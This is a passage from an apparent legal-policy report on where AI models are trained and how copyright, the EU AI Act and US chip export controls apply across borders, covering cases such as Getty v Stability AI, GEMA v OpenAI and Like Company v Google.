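The US trade office's 2026 Special 301 report, which reviews intellectual property protection abroad, acknowledges that companies hold views on AI training. Complete Music Update (2026) remarks that it might be "slightly hypocritical" for American officials to demand that other countries close their loopholes while American judges find training to be fair use. For the same reason, an American WTO case against Japan or the EU is unlikely. The United States would find it easier to challenge India's royalties,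 since American developers would pay much of them, and it could threaten tariffs instead of going to the WTO.

### Whether an opt-out is a formality

Critics of the EU's exception also object to the opt-out itself. Under the Berne Convention, authors' rights "shall not be subject to any formality". Bersh argues that requiring authors to attach a machine-readable notice to keep control over training is a formality, much like requiring them to register the work. This requirement can be hard to meet, because saving an image for the web can strip out the notice, and a copy that someone else posts may never have had one. According to the law firm CMS, the European Commission was still asking in January 2026 which opt-out signals developers can reliably detect.

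Vyas and Badwal reply that Berne bans formalities only for the "enjoyment" and "exercise" of rights, and leaves the "extent of protection" to national law. They argue that an opt-out affects how far a right reaches, not whether the author has it. They rely on a statement Germany made at the 1908 revision of the convention, which considered conditions that are part of the protection itself permissible, but not outside steps that an author must take to secure protection. But Germany's examples of forbidden steps included "the reservation of rights", which is very close to what the EU demands, so the statement seems to help Bersh at least as much.

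Vyas and Badwal's other argument is better. If an exception passes the three-step test, a country may apply it to every author without their consent, so they conclude that an opt-out gives authors more than Berne requires. Bersh accepts this principle but denies that the EU's exception passes the test.

The dispute therefore comes back to whether Article 4 passes the test. Defenders say that it does little harm because owners can opt out. But if it passes only for that reason, a foreign author who has never heard of the opt-out loses a right that Berne guarantees without formalities. The EU would be safer arguing that Article 4 would pass even without an opt-out, but that would amount to saying that Berne gives owners no right to refuse training, which few European authors would welcome.

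### Why location still matters

The test is vague enough for lawyers to defend all six rules. Italian law now contains the same uncertainty. A statute of September 2025 allows mining for AI "without prejudice to the provisions of the Berne Convention", as quoted by Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations. The statute does not define what Berne permits, so Italian courts will have to decide that.

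Berne also makes the extent of an author's protection depend on the law of the country where the author claims it. If a developer copies a French novelist's book in Singapore, the novelist's claim therefore depends on section 244, even if the same act would infringe copyright in Australia. National treatment entitles the novelist to the same protection as a Singaporean author, who may have none against such copying.

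Countries with strict copyright rules cannot easily stop developers from training elsewhere. Australia can make developers pay for copying done in Australia, but it has to give foreign authors the same terms as its own, and its copyright law does not apply to copying in a Singapore data centre. A developer can buy licences and train in Australia, or train in Singapore without them, and neither country is clearly breaking its treaties.

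## Getty Images v Stability AI: a model trained abroad and offered in Britain

A lawsuit in London has tested whether a copyright owner can sue in Britain over a model trained abroad. Getty Images, an American company that licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in January 2023. Stability is an English company that offers Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Stability accepts that at least some of the training images came from Getty's websites, but Getty lost on copyright in November 2025. Getty's appeal was heard a year later.

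### Where the copying happened

A developer makes many separate copies while building a model, and each can fall under a different country's law. The High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) describes the steps behind Stable Diffusion.

| Step | What happened | Law that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg, published 5.85 billion web links to images, with captions | German law, for any copying LAION did there |
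| Storage | The developers downloaded the images to Amazon servers, outside Britain by Stability's account | The law of the country where the servers are |
| Training | Chips on the same servers made temporary copies | The same |
| Weights | British users downloaded the finished model, perhaps millions of times | British law, if the weights are an "infringing copy" |
| Hosted use | Stability's DreamStudio service ran the model on servers abroad | Not the British rules on importing copies |
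| Output | Pictures reached British users | British law, if a picture copies a protected work |

LAION supplied links instead of pictures, so someone had to download the pictures before training could start, and the country where they did so determined which copyright law applied. One expert witness said that developers typically store the training data on a desktop or laptop during early work. If an engineer had done that in London, Getty could have sued over copying in Britain.

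### Why Getty gave up its training claim

Getty originally claimed that Stability had copied its photographs in Britain while developing the model. Stability said that all the training took place abroad, and asked the court to dismiss the claim before trial. The judge, Joanna Smith, refused. But by the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training or development in Britain, and abandoned the claim. CMS attributes this to weak evidence and jurisdictional hurdles that Getty had failed to overcome through disclosure and questioning witnesses.

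Getty also dropped its claim about the model's output, because Stability had blocked the prompts Getty had used to produce its examples. A related claim about database rights ended along with the other two.

The court therefore never decided whether a developer may train on copyrighted pictures in Britain. It also made no finding about where Stability had trained the model. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a short ruling that December, the judge insisted that the order record how Getty had pursued the claims and then abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), she wrote that Getty might still be able to sue in the country where the training happened. Getty has a parallel case in the United States.

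The burden of proof clearly helped Stability, because a developer knows which data centre it rented and where its engineers worked, but a photographer has to find this out through expensive litigation.

### An article, but not an infringing copy

Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on three sections of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Section 22 forbids importing an "infringing copy" into Britain except for private use, and section 23 forbids selling or distributing one. Both apply only to someone who knows, or has reason to believe, that the copy is infringing. Under section 27(3), an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

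A printer can legally produce a novel in a country where the novel's copyright has expired, but a British bookseller who knowingly imports those copies for sale infringes copyright if the novel is still protected in Britain. Section 27(3) is thus a limited extraterritorial rule, and Getty argued that it covered model weights as well as books.

The judge rejected Stability's argument that an "article" must be a physical object. The Act treats storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying, and in her view this includes cloud storage. If only physical objects counted, authors would lose protection whenever someone dealt in electronic copies.

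Getty lost on the meaning of "infringing copy". It argued that section 27(3) concerns only how an article was made. Because training requires copying the pictures, Getty said, training in Britain would have infringed copyright, and the resulting weights would be an infringing copy even if they contained no pictures. It relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy although it held the copied data for only a fraction of a second. The judge, who in effect read the section as a rule about the article itself, answered that the chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data, and that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's photographs.

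One expert pointed out that LAION's full dataset takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights of the first versions of Stable Diffusion fit in 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less. This shows that the weights cannot store every picture, but it does not rule out that they store some. Experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of some training images, probably because those images appear many times in the data.

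Getty did not allege that the model had memorised any of Getty's pictures, so a claimant who can prove memorisation might still succeed despite the ruling. The law firm A&O Shearman's note *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* therefore limits its conclusion to models that do not store or reproduce copyright works.

Getty won part of its trade mark claim because early versions of the model sometimes put Getty or iStock watermarks on the pictures they generated. The judge found some infringement even where customers used the model through Stability's hosted services. Trade mark law applied to the pictures that British customers saw, so it did not matter where the model was trained.

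### What the appeal can change

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying that reasonable lawyers might differ over the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty argues that the phrase does not require an actual copy, according to Tobitt (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of 9 November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing. A British music industry body intervened on offshore training. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

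If Getty wins, it will already have most of the factual findings it needs about downloads, because the judge made them in case her reading of the Act was wrong. She found that downloading the model in Britain amounted to importing it, that Stability had distributed several versions in the course of business, and that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that the training data had been scraped without the owners' consent. In an internal chat from June 2022, before the model's release, staff discussed the possibility that a legal fight would limit them to training on public domain data.

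Even then, hosted services would not infringe. Getty accepted that a customer who uses DreamStudio never receives a copy of the model, and the High Court held that remote software services could never infringe sections 22 and 23. Many commercial chatbots work the same way. A victory for Getty would therefore mostly affect developers who publish their weights, and a developer could avoid the import rule by keeping its weights on a foreign server.

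### The Munich rulings on memorised songs

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided a week after the London judgment, a Munich court reached a different conclusion about model weights. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The court inferred that the models contained the lyrics, and held that this was copying even though the models stored the words only as numerical parameters. The ruling was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

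GEMA could show that the model output its members' lyrics, while Getty had no comparable proof. But the courts also seem to disagree in principle. The London judge described weights as purely the product of learned patterns, whereas the Munich court accepted that learned patterns can amount to a copy.

The same Munich court went further in *GEMA v Suno*, a case against an American music generator over six compositions. As The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) recounts, the judges compared the model to a compressed JPEG or MP3 file, which can reproduce a work without storing it exactly. They also ruled on the training in the United States. German law on collecting societies let GEMA bring that claim in Germany, and the court applied American law to it, devoting 30 pages to fair use. It found that Suno had infringed copyright by taking songs from YouTube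 in a way that bypassed download restrictions.

Developers therefore cannot assume that only the courts of the country where they train a model will judge that training. The choice of country still matters, because the Munich court applied the law of the place where the copying happened. If Suno had trained in Singapore, a court taking the same approach would have applied Singapore's law, which has a more permissive exception. Suno might have lost anyway, since that exception requires lawful access. A photographer or picture agency might not be able to bring a similar case in Germany, because GEMA's right to sue there came from rules on collecting societies.

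Courts can also act on a model's output, no matter where the model was trained. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### Rättzén's argument about location

A year before the London judgment, the intellectual property lawyer Rättzén argued in *Location Is All You Need* (2024) that developers can easily move datasets and computing almost anywhere, so they can train a model where copying is lawful and sell it where copying is not.

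Rättzén calls this a loophole in the international copyright system. OpenAI had already argued, in lobbying the American patent office, that copyright barriers could "drive innovation to a foreign jurisdiction with relaxed copyright constraints". Rättzén had seen no such move by 2024, but OpenAI's argument shows that at least one leading developer had considered the possibility.

The Getty judgment largely supports this argument. Getty's lawyer warned that companies could carry out infringing acts abroad and then import the results, but the judge did not think Parliament had meant the Act to cover a model that is not itself a copy. The Munich rulings limit the argument when a model has memorised works.

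Suppose a developer copies a British picture agency's archive of five million photographs from its public website. The developer trains one model on the photographs in Singapore, a second in the United States and a third in Australia, and sells all three in Britain. None of the models has memorised any of the photographs.

The agency probably has no claim over training done in Singapore, provided the developer had lawful access to the website. In the United States, the outcome depends on fair use, which is still unsettled for generative AI. Australia has no exception for training, so the agency should win there if it can prove the copying happened in Australia.

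Under the High Court's ruling, the agency could not use the import rules to stop any of the three models in Britain, even the Australian one, whose training broke local law. If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's reading, the agency could act against downloads of all three, including the Singaporean one, whose training was lawful. Section 27(3) depends on whether the training would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in Britain. It probably would have, because Britain's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research.

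On either reading, the developer's safest course is to train in Singapore and offer the model as a hosted service. If the model had memorised a few of the photographs, the agency could claim for those, but it would not be paid for the rest of the archive.

### The comparison with patents

Patent law has dealt with a similar problem. A company may hold a British patent on a method of making a chemical but not on the chemical itself. If a rival uses the method in a country where the company has no patent, the rival does not infringe there. But Article 28 of TRIPS requires members to let the owner of a process patent stop others from importing or selling a product "obtained directly by that process", so the company can keep the rival's chemical out of Britain.

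Copyright treaties have no equivalent rule. Article 16 of the Berne Convention makes infringing copies liable to seizure, even if they come from a country where the work is not protected. But it covers imports only if they are reproductions of the work, and a model trained on a million novels that retains none of them is not obviously a reproduction of any of them.

Rättzén proposes that governments treat a trained model as the product of a process and revise the copyright treaties along the lines of patent law. A country could then restrict a model on its own market without claiming to regulate copying in Singapore. The location of the training, which defeated Getty's main claim, would no longer matter.

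Copyright owners would still have to prove that a developer used their works. Article 34 of TRIPS requires countries to let courts, in some circumstances, order a defendant to prove that it did not use a patented process. A similar rule for AI could put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the training records.

### What the treaty change would cost

The weakest point in the comparison with patents is the number of owners involved. A manufacturer can search a register for patents on the process it plans to use, but copyright arises automatically, no complete register of it exists, and a developer may copy billions of works. According to the technical evidence in the Getty case, a single image has only a limited effect on the weights. If every owner could block imports, one photographer could keep a whole model off the market or demand far more than the photograph's contribution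 was worth. Giving owners a right to payment, but no right to block the model, would avoid much of this problem, though someone would still have to divide the money.

Rättzén also warns about conflicting laws. The EU has already tried to apply its copyright rules to training abroad through recital 106 of the AI Act. If other countries did the same, a developer could face incompatible demands about the same training. A treaty could set one standard, but if it only gave each country an import right, developers would have to satisfy the strictest large market or make separate models. Singapore and Japan would then lose much of the benefit of their permissive laws.

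The treaty would also be hard to draft. A right to stop imports would not cover models hosted abroad unless it extended to remote access. The treaty would have to define which models come "directly" from the copying, since a developer can train a second model on the first one's answers without using the original works. Governments would also have to treat domestic and foreign models alike. In 1989 a GATT panel ruled against the United States because its special procedure for patent complaints about imports treated foreign goods less favourably than its ordinary courts treated domestic ones.

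Rättzén considers regulating a model's output instead of its training. Such rules would be easier to apply across borders, as Getty's trade mark claim suggests, and developers could still choose where to train. But authors would receive nothing when a model learned from their work without reproducing it, and this is the main complaint of many authors.

The greatest obstacle to a treaty change is political. Revising the Berne Convention requires a unanimous vote, so any member could block the change by voting against it, and the countries that permit training have good reason to do so.

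## The EU's attempt to apply its copyright rules to training abroad

A government can respond to offshore training without a new copyright treaty. The EU did so in its AI Act, which requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A statement in the Act's preamble applies this duty to models trained anywhere in the world. Lawyers disagree about whether that statement has any legal force, and the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice is unlikely to settle the matter.

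### The duty and the recital

Under Article 53(1)(c), the policy must in particular enable the developer to identify and respect the opt-outs that copyright owners make under the EU's text-and-data-mining exception. The duty also covers developers who publish their weights for free. The article does not mention where training takes place.

Recital 106 of the AI Act extends the copyright duty to every provider on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training occur. The stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes this aim as preventing regulatory arbitrage.

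Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Judges use them to interpret the articles, but the Court of Justice has consistently held that a recital cannot create rights or duties by itself. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that the extension to training abroad appears only in the recital. A developer fined for ignoring opt-outs when training in Singapore could therefore argue that Article 53 requires compliance with EU copyright law, which did not apply there. The Commission would reply that the Act covers every provider on the EU market, wherever it is established, and that the recital only explains what the policy must include.

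### Extending copyright or setting a condition of sale

Suppose a French newspaper has opted out of text and data mining, and a developer copies its articles in Singapore, trains a model on them and offers the model in Paris. If the EU had extended its copyright law to Singapore, the newspaper could sue for infringement and claim damages. If the EU has only set a condition for selling models, the copying remains lawful, and the Commission can act against the developer but the newspaper has no claim to damages.

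In *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post from November 2024, the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais rejects the first reading and doubts the second. Under the EU's rules on conflicts between national laws, copying a work falls under the law of the place where it happens. Offering the finished model in Paris involves no further mining, so it cannot turn the earlier copying into an infringement. In his view, the recital adds a rule that Article 53 lacks rather than explaining the article. He also finds it odd to punish a developer for not complying with EU copyright law when it has obeyed every copyright rule that applied to it.

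Abbamonte, whom Quintais quotes, defends the recital by calling the duty a "market entry requirement", much like a product safety rule. The scholar Eleonora Rosati, who also defends it, goes further. She argues that copying abroad can be so essential to a model used in the EU that EU law may treat the copying and the use as parts of one process. Quintais replies that copyright law and the AI Act both separate training a model from putting it on the market.

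Abbamonte's version is easier to defend. A developer in Munich has to honour the newspaper's opt-out, and it would be at a disadvantage if a competitor could ignore it in Singapore and sell to the same customers. It is also not unusual for a country to refuse goods produced lawfully elsewhere. The EU bans most seal products, for example, even if Canadian hunters killed the seals legally. But the seal ban is in the binding part of an EU regulation. The legislators could have put the sentence about foreign training into Article 53 but did not, so it is hard to see why a court should treat it as binding.

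Peukert, whom Quintais also discusses, takes a middle position and would apply the duty if the developer scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais thinks ordinary copyright rules already produce much the same result, because scraping a server in Lyon has a clear connection with the EU. If he is right, the developer in Singapore may have to honour the newspaper's opt-out after all. The developer could avoid this by using a dataset that someone else had collected. Common Crawl, which archives the web, and LAION, which compiled the image links used to train Stable Diffusion, do not provide general-purpose models, so the Act's copyright duties do not apply to them.

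*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025), a paper for a Brussels think tank, warns that the uncertainty makes AI harder to develop and adopt in Europe, and that stricter copyright rules alone are unlikely to secure fair pay for creators. According to ActuIA's *The CSPLA launches a mission on the applicable law for AI models*, France asked its advisory council on copyright to study which country's law governs models sold in the EU, with conclusions due in December 2025.

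### What developers agreed to in the code of practice

The EU has partly avoided the problem by asking developers for a promise. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it can use it to show compliance with the Act. The copyright chapter covers all the general-purpose models that a signatory places on the EU market and makes no exception for those trained abroad. Signatories commit to:

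- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and carry it out;
- crawl the web without getting around paywalls or similar barriers, and avoid sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial infringers;
- follow robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated visitors what they may read, as well as other widely used machine-readable opt-outs;
- take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works unlawfully;
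- name a contact to whom copyright owners can complain.

Quintais called the first draft "voluntary extraterritoriality" and considered it more promising than the recital. A signatory that ignores an opt-out while training a model in Singapore cannot easily object that EU law does not apply there, because it agreed to honour opt-outs for every model it offers in the EU.

The final code leaves out an important safeguard from that draft, which asked developers to check, before signing a contract with a supplier of training data, whether the supplier had respected opt-outs. Its commitments on crawling cover only the signatory's own crawlers and those that others run on its behalf, so a developer that downloads a ready-made dataset largely escapes them. The code also states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

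By August 2025 the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no major Chinese developer was on the initial list. Developers that did not sign still need a copyright policy, but they must show in some other way that it is adequate. They are also the most likely to challenge recital 106 in court, since they never agreed to follow it.

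The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, and it can ask the developer to comply, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

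Under recital 108, the Commission is supposed to check whether a developer has met its duties without assessing the training data work by work. It could fine a developer that had no copyright policy, or perhaps one whose crawlers routinely ignored robots.txt, but it would not decide whether a particular article went into a model.

The newspaper may get more help from Article 53(1)(d), which separately requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template for the summary includes the names of the most heavily scraped websites, so the newspaper might learn that the developer had used its site. But the list would not show where the training took place. Getty Images had to drop its training claim in London partly because it could not prove where Stability AI had done the training.

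### Whether a trading partner could attack the condition

If recital 106 is effective, the EU has a rule about how models are trained. It could object to one of two models that perform identically because that model's developer ignored copyright holders' opt-outs. A government that permits such training might complain to the WTO that the EU was imposing its copyright policy on other countries.

The complaint would be difficult to win. The duty applies equally to European and foreign developers and sets no quota. A Singaporean developer has to learn EU rules that differ from Singapore's, but national treatment under GATS does not require a country to compensate for disadvantages that result from a supplier being foreign. The TBT Agreement might not apply at all, because whether a developer honoured an opt-out has little to do with the characteristics of the finished model. In 2014 the WTO's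 Appellate Body held that the EU's seal ban did not lay down product characteristics, and it did not decide when a rule about production methods falls under the agreement.

The EU would be in a worse position if it had to rely on a general exception. GATT allows measures necessary to secure compliance with a country's own laws, including copyright law. But if Quintais is right, a developer that trains in Singapore does not break EU copyright law, so the measure would have no breach to prevent. The EU might instead invoke the public morals exception and argue that Europeans think it wrong to profit from authors' work against their will. That exception covered the aim of the EU's ban on seal products, but the EU still lost part of that case because it had applied its exemption for Inuit hunters unevenly.

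The EU's copyright condition seems fairly safe at the WTO as long as the EU requires only that developers have a copyright policy and applies that requirement evenly. It would be easier to challenge if the Commission withdrew models from the EU market because of training that was lawful where it took place. The United States could also respond with tariffs before a WTO panel ruled.

### Like Company v Google

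A Hungarian lawsuit gave the Court of Justice its first chance to rule on how EU law treats generative AI. The plaintiff, Like Company, runs free, ad-funded news sites. It says Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, infringed its rights between June 2023 and May 2024.

Its main example is an article about Kozsó, a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Asked to summarise the article, Gemini described a special pool 25 metres long and the objections of critics. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), none of this was in the article.

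Like Company relies on a right related to copyright, rather than on copyright itself. Article 15 of the 2019 copyright directive gives this right to press publishers established in the EU, and it covers the online use of their publications. An American newspaper that is not established in the EU does not have this right.

A court near Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Court held a hearing in March 2026. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had urged the judges to be cautious and called the reference "factually murky". Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General advises the Court independently, and the judges often follow the advice but do not have to.

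### Szpunar on training

Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the training questions, which he regards as hypothetical and therefore inadmissible. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), his reasons are that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only use the publishers' right covers.

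He nevertheless discusses them at length. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he says he wants to assist the Court fully, but that he sometimes offers "a provisional view only" on hypothetical matters and may refine it in later cases.

One of these matters is whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU. The opinion discusses this in its hypothetical part, so neither side in the dispute over recital 106 can rely on the discussion as settled law. If the judges accept that the training questions are inadmissible, they will not rule on offshore training, and the recital will remain untested.

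On training itself, Szpunar considers that using protected works involves reproducing them. This means a developer in the EU needs either permission or an exception. He finds that the text-and-data-mining exception generally covers the copying, subject to two limits:

- The developer must have lawful access to the works. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains that this rules out obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries.
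- The developer must respect opt-outs.

This is more generous than the European Copyright Society's earlier position (2025). It thought the exception could cover some training operations, but certainly not every stage from assembling a dataset to generating text or images.

Szpunar also concludes that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading. The second step is the hardest for the EU's exception to pass. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce the income from it. But he observes that copyright does not protect owners from competition as such, and that licensing each work individually would involve considerable transaction costs.

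A WTO panel might not be convinced, because the panel that ruled on music in American bars gave great weight to lost income at this step. The EU could reply that owners who want to sell licences can opt out first, but that would revive the dispute over whether the opt-out is a formality.

If the Court adopts Szpunar's view of training, developers will have less to gain from leaving the EU. Singapore also requires lawful access, so the main advantage of training there would be the freedom to ignore opt-outs. Recital 106 is meant to remove that advantage.

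### Szpunar on answers given in the EU

The Court is much more likely to rule on Gemini's answers. When a user asks about the news, Gemini can fetch articles from the web and base its answer on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Szpunar considers this an online use of the articles and concludes that the EU may regulate it without violating the principle of territoriality.

EU law usually locates an online act by the public it targets. Szpunar suggested in an earlier case that it might be enough that people in the EU can reach the content, according to The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*. A chatbot that answers Hungarians in Hungarian about a Hungarian website should meet either standard, wherever Google trained the model or keeps its servers.

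A publisher's right covers how an article is written, not the facts it reports. On Szpunar's approach, a chatbot can infringe this right by getting around a paywall or another effective technical barrier to reach an article, or by reusing the article's expression so recognisably in its answer that the reader no longer needs the original. A paraphrased answer is not automatically lawful. If answers to questions about an article systematically reuse its expression in this way, the provider also generally infringes the publisher's right to control who makes the article available to the public.

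The provider is liable if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent them. Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers consent to these uses by leaving their articles open to everyone. Even so, Like Company could well lose, because Szpunar thinks the dolphin example probably does not meet his test and that Google seems to have suitable safeguards.

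Schrepel objects that much of this reasoning depends on unproven claims about the market. He counts 34 such claims in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers have strong bargaining power because they can block chatbots from their sites. But as the opinion itself notes, Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may also disappear from search results.

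Schrepel is right that this weakens the opt-out, although the problem is smaller for training. Since 2023 Google has offered websites a separate setting to keep their pages out of Gemini's training without affecting their place in search. The code of practice only encourages companies with search engines to ensure that honouring an opt-out does not harm a site's indexing.

Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation. When the CJEU received the reference, The IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025) gave 2027 as the expected year of judgment.

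### If other countries did the same

The EU hopes its AI rules will become a global standard. *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence* (Milejska, 2026) contrasts this ambition with the territorial limits of copyright. No country outside the EU seems to have enacted an equivalent of recital 106.

Britain came close to adopting a similar rule in January 2025, when the House of Lords voted to make developers of general-purpose models with links to the UK comply with British copyright law. The amendment's wording on the jurisdiction of "copyright-relevant acts" was almost the same as the EU's, but the amendment would have put it in the binding text of the statute. The government opposed the amendment, and the House of Commons removed it.

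The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 resembles the EU's approach in that it would require developers to disclose the protected works they used and would let owners refuse such use. It is stricter in that it would also make commercial developers pay. Authors living abroad would be paid only if their own country gave Brazilians equivalent rights, which is hard to reconcile with national treatment under the Berne Convention.

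If several countries attached copyright conditions to the sale of models, a developer could usually meet all of them at once. Singapore allows developers to train on works whose owners object, but does not require it. A developer could therefore leave out every work reserved by its owner under any of the laws and sell the same model everywhere. The strictest large market would in effect set the rules for training, and Singapore's exception would be of little use to developers that wanted to sell there.

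Payments could accumulate much faster. If 20 countries each charged 2 per cent of a developer's worldwide revenue for the same training, the developer would owe 40 per cent of that revenue, but it would owe at most 2 per cent if each country charged that rate only on revenue from local customers. Countries that want to copy the EU but charge for training would therefore need to agree on what each may charge for.

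Rules on the timing of opt-outs would be harder to coordinate. A crawler can obey the opt-outs it finds when it visits a site, but a country might also require developers to respect later ones. Removing one newspaper's influence from a finished model is difficult, and retraining the model could cost more than a small market is worth. A developer might stop offering the model there instead, in which case the country would lose access to it and the newspaper would still receive no licence fee.

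## Whether AI developers have moved to escape rules

Copyright law gives developers a reason to train abroad, but there is no well-documented case of a leading developer moving its training for that reason. Stability AI says it trained Stable Diffusion outside Britain, but nothing in the Getty trial showed that copyright was the motive. The best-documented moves are by Chinese companies avoiding American controls on chips, and perhaps on investment, rather than AI safety rules.

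### Chinese models trained in Southeast Asia

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, but the controls did not cover renting those chips to Chinese companies in data centres elsewhere. By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were using this gap to train their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), which republished a Financial Times report. Offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China.

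The Chinese companies usually leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to buy the chips, but a Malaysian data centre owner could buy the same chips without one and rent them out. The Commerce Department confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement applies to such subsidiaries wherever they are, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains.

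A developer also has to get its data to the chips. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* cites a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation that found Chinese engineers had taken hard drives full of training data into Malaysian data centres.

It is hard to tell how much training moved. Faisal (2026), in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*, describes a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. But the count does not separate training from running finished models, which Alibaba and ByteDance also do in the region.

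Moving training abroad worked for at least a year. By late 2025 Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao were among the best language models in the world. DeepSeek also succeeded while training its models in China, partly with Nvidia chips it had bought before the American bans. Chinese law barred companies from taking private data out of the country, so they still had to do some training there to customise models for Chinese clients.

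The American government was slow to respond. A Biden administration rule would have closed the gap, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, also relaxed the original control. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. On 12 November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were still trying to rent more capacity abroad before Washington tightened the rules.

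A new rule took effect a week later, on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of a standard measure of processing power. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, while a large training run uses tens of thousands. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

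Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the effect on training will not be clear before mid-February 2027, but lenders reacted sooner. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres were on hold even before the government published the rule (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Four loans worth $7.8 billion then ran into delays, though no one has reported a cancellation (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, citing Bloomberg).

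Malaysia told its data centres to follow the American rules on AI chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), even though it had a lot of investment to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. The United States had this leverage because the data centres need its chips. A country that had only passed a safety law would not have the same leverage over a foreign data centre.

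### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until it became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

The company's motive is uncertain. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that it may have wanted to avoid the American chip controls and the American rules that largely bar US investment in Chinese AI. The US Treasury was reportedly examining an investment in Manus by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley firm.

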